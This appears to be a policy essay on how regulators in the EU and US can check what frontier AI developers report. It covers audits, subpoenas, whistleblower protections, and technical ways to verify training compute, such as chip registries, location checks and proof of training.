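Until August, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had not yet reached an agreement with Anthropic about its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now compel access and is building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

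An evaluation can show whether a model has an ability its developer denied or whether its safeguards work as described, but it reveals much less about the past. Testing a finished model won't establish how much compute the developer used to train it or whether an earlier version broke into another company's systems.

Evaluations also need skilled staff. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A later count puts the unit at 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is fewer than four people for each of the roughly 10 companies that received safety questions, and some of the 36 are presumably managers or lawyers.

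The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 staff between them, and the Commission expects them to gain about 40 more posts in total in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. For now, staffing probably limits the number of thorough checks more than the law does.

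### Subpoenas in the United States

The US has no equivalent of the AI Office, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make companies hand over evidence about unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that Anthropic thinks the investigation might bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

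Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain internal messages and test logs as well as the final report. They can then compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew at the time. This makes subpoenas a good way to expose false statements, and sometimes omissions.

FTC investigations are less suitable for routine checks because they deal with harm to consumers, and no general federal law requires AI developers to report their training compute or incidents. A company could therefore leave an incident out of its public statements without breaking federal law, unless the omission made those statements misleading. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings about the AI companies.

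### The White House accord and outside auditors

Six companies have agreed to let outsiders check their safety practices more regularly. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

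These dates are for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. No AI law requires the audits, although the FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the standards exist, so early contracts may need changing if they give auditors too little access.

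An audit of internal controls checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. For example, an auditor might confirm that staff investigate every serious security alert within a day. That would make unreported incidents less likely, but it wouldn't show that the company had reported every incident.

### What an auditor needs to find an omission

Financial auditors check that recorded sales are real by picking sales from the accounts and looking for the delivery notes. To check that no sale is missing, they work in the opposite direction, starting with the delivery notes and looking for each one in the accounts.

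An auditor of AI incidents can do the same. If a company hands over its incident reports, the auditor can compare them with system logs to check their accuracy. To look for unreported incidents, the auditor has to start with records the company keeps for other reasons, such as security alerts or customer complaints, and check whether the serious ones led to a report.

Suppose monitoring software raised 10,000 alerts last year, and 100 of them were reportable incidents that the company left out. An auditor who examines 300 alerts at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those incidents. If the company left out only two, the chance falls to about 6%. Random samples can therefore reveal a widespread failure to report, but auditors need other clues to find a few serious omissions.

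Training compute can be checked more completely, because a company's chips can run for only a limited number of hours. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which can run for a total of 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. Its records assign 190 million of these to named training runs, experiments and customer services. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the other 26 million hours, almost four times the EU threshold. They may have been idle, but the auditor can ask the company to account for those hours. The auditor cannot do this check if the company provides records for only one declared training run.

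The auditor also has to choose the period the audit covers. For example, the outside review of the Hugging Face breach covered an 18-day window that excluded the early signs in May. An auditor who can choose the dates, draw the samples and interview staff privately has a much better chance of finding what a company left out.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposed scale with four levels of assurance for audits. The top level includes short-notice inspections, tests that destroy samples of hardware, and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed the scale say its highest levels are not yet feasible.

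### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that auditors didn't think to look for. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous and still answer the AI Office's questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

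Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel, and members of the public have a complaint tool, but neither is anonymous. The public tool also doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so it isn't the right place to report that a developer hid an incident or understated its compute.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel. An employee who notices a problem by chance may not have a safety role, and so may not be protected.

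Employees who work with outside evaluators may be less certain of their position. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the reason given was the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

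The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. A message could help an evaluator and still break a confidentiality policy, so readers would need to see both the messages and the policy to judge. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people to whom staff can make protected disclosures, so it may offer little help in such a case, whoever is right. Companies and evaluators could avoid some disputes by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, what staff may share.

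A whistleblower can reveal that something is missing but usually can't say how much. If a regulator receives three reports about one company and none about another, the second company may be more careful, or its employees may be more afraid to speak up.

### Verifying compute with technical records

In April 2026 Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and had no independent technical way to verify them. Ansari rates 20 possible methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Methods rated "near-term" need engineering work but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype suitable for regulation.

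| Method | What it can show | Main limit | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Which customer used how many chip-hours | Covers only rented chips | Deployable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips were probably training a model | Produces some false alarms | Deployable now with cooperation |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site runs large amounts of hardware | Can't reliably tell AI from other heavy computing | Deployable now for rough checks |
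| Physical inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Needs many staff and isn't continuous | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Doesn't show what the chip computes | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Doesn't show what the chip computes | Near-term |
| Secure counters on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs new or modified hardware | Requires R&D |
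| Signed statements from the chip | Which software it ran | Unproven for large clusters | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run produced a given model | No efficient, proven protocol | Requires R&D |

**Cloud records** are the easiest place to start, because providers already collect them for billing. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A provider could alert a regulator when a customer passes a quarter of that amount, without looking at the customer's code or data. The regulator could then check whether the customer had notified the EU. But chip-hours also include experiments and inference, so a high total would justify further questions. And when a developer such as Google trains in its own data centres, no outside provider has billing records to check its report against.

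Workload classifiers can narrow the search, but they may also flag many jobs that aren't training runs. In one test that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If 500 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is right about 95% of both training runs and other jobs, it would correctly flag 475 training runs and wrongly flag 475 other jobs, so half of its flags would be false alarms.

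**A chip registry** would track each advanced chip from the factory to its final owner. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so a registry could start with complete production figures. Regulators would then have a total for measuring how complete their records are, which most AI records lack.

Existing public records are much less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to their owners, but matched only 15% of the 20.2 million to specific data centres. That search covered only large facilities, so governments could probably find more. A registry would also help against smuggling, because officials would know which chips were missing instead of estimating how many.

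Signal timing could verify some of the registry's locations. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

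**Hardware that records its own use** would give the most direct evidence about training compute. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to provide evidence to regulators. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years for enough companies to install. If work began now, regulators could start relying on them between about 2032 and 2034.

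The H100 can also produce a signed statement about the software it runs, a process called *attestation*. According to Ansari, the feature doesn't yet support work spread across several chips. It therefore couldn't verify a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's, which used up to 16,384 chips at once.

**Proof of training** would let a verifier check a declared run after it finished. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. The verifier, who needs access to the weights and data, repeats some of those intervals and checks that the results match the saved weights. Repeating 1% of the training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 308,000 H100-hours, or roughly $600,000 at $2 an hour. The verifier would not learn from this check whether the developer had carried out another run.

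### Privacy, cost and trust between rival states

Technical checks can expose more information than a regulator needs. Chip-hours may reveal when a company plans to release a model, and a map of chip locations could help someone plan a theft. Direct access to a model carries similar risks if the regulator's systems aren't secure. A regulator can reduce these risks by asking for totals first, and for details only when the totals don't match.

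The cost of checking reports depends on the method. Billing records already exist, but inspections require money for salaries, travel and technical training. One design for secure counters would add about 400 million transistors to a chip with 80 billion, an increase of 0.5%. Designing and testing the new chips and replacing the old ones would probably cost more than the extra transistors.

Rival states would also have to trust the equipment. If an American company designed the counters, Chinese officials might suspect that the devices sent back other information besides the count, and American officials would have the same worry about Chinese equipment. Ansari describes proposals to make the security components open source, so that each side could inspect the design. Under another proposal, both sides would run their checks on a neutral computing cluster they both trust. A system that only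 counts operations would probably be easier to accept than one that lets a foreign government switch chips off.

Ansari argues that the equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. International nuclear inspectors work in a similar way, combining records of declared material with visits and remote surveillance. This standard is more realistic, but states would still have to agree on what happens after an inspector finds a broken seal.

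Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include protections for whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states could, at least technically, monitor declared data centres and track new chips. They assume that inspectors have continuing access to the data centres and that governments can halt chip production if tracking fails. They don't assess the legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which could easily prevent an agreement.

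They consider it much harder to find existing chips that a state hasn't declared, especially if developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute. A registry that starts today won't automatically include chips sold years ago. Two of the eight proposals include no measures for finding hidden chips. The other six rely on sources such as satellite images, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, which can reveal individual sites but can't prove to a rival state that no undeclared sites remain.
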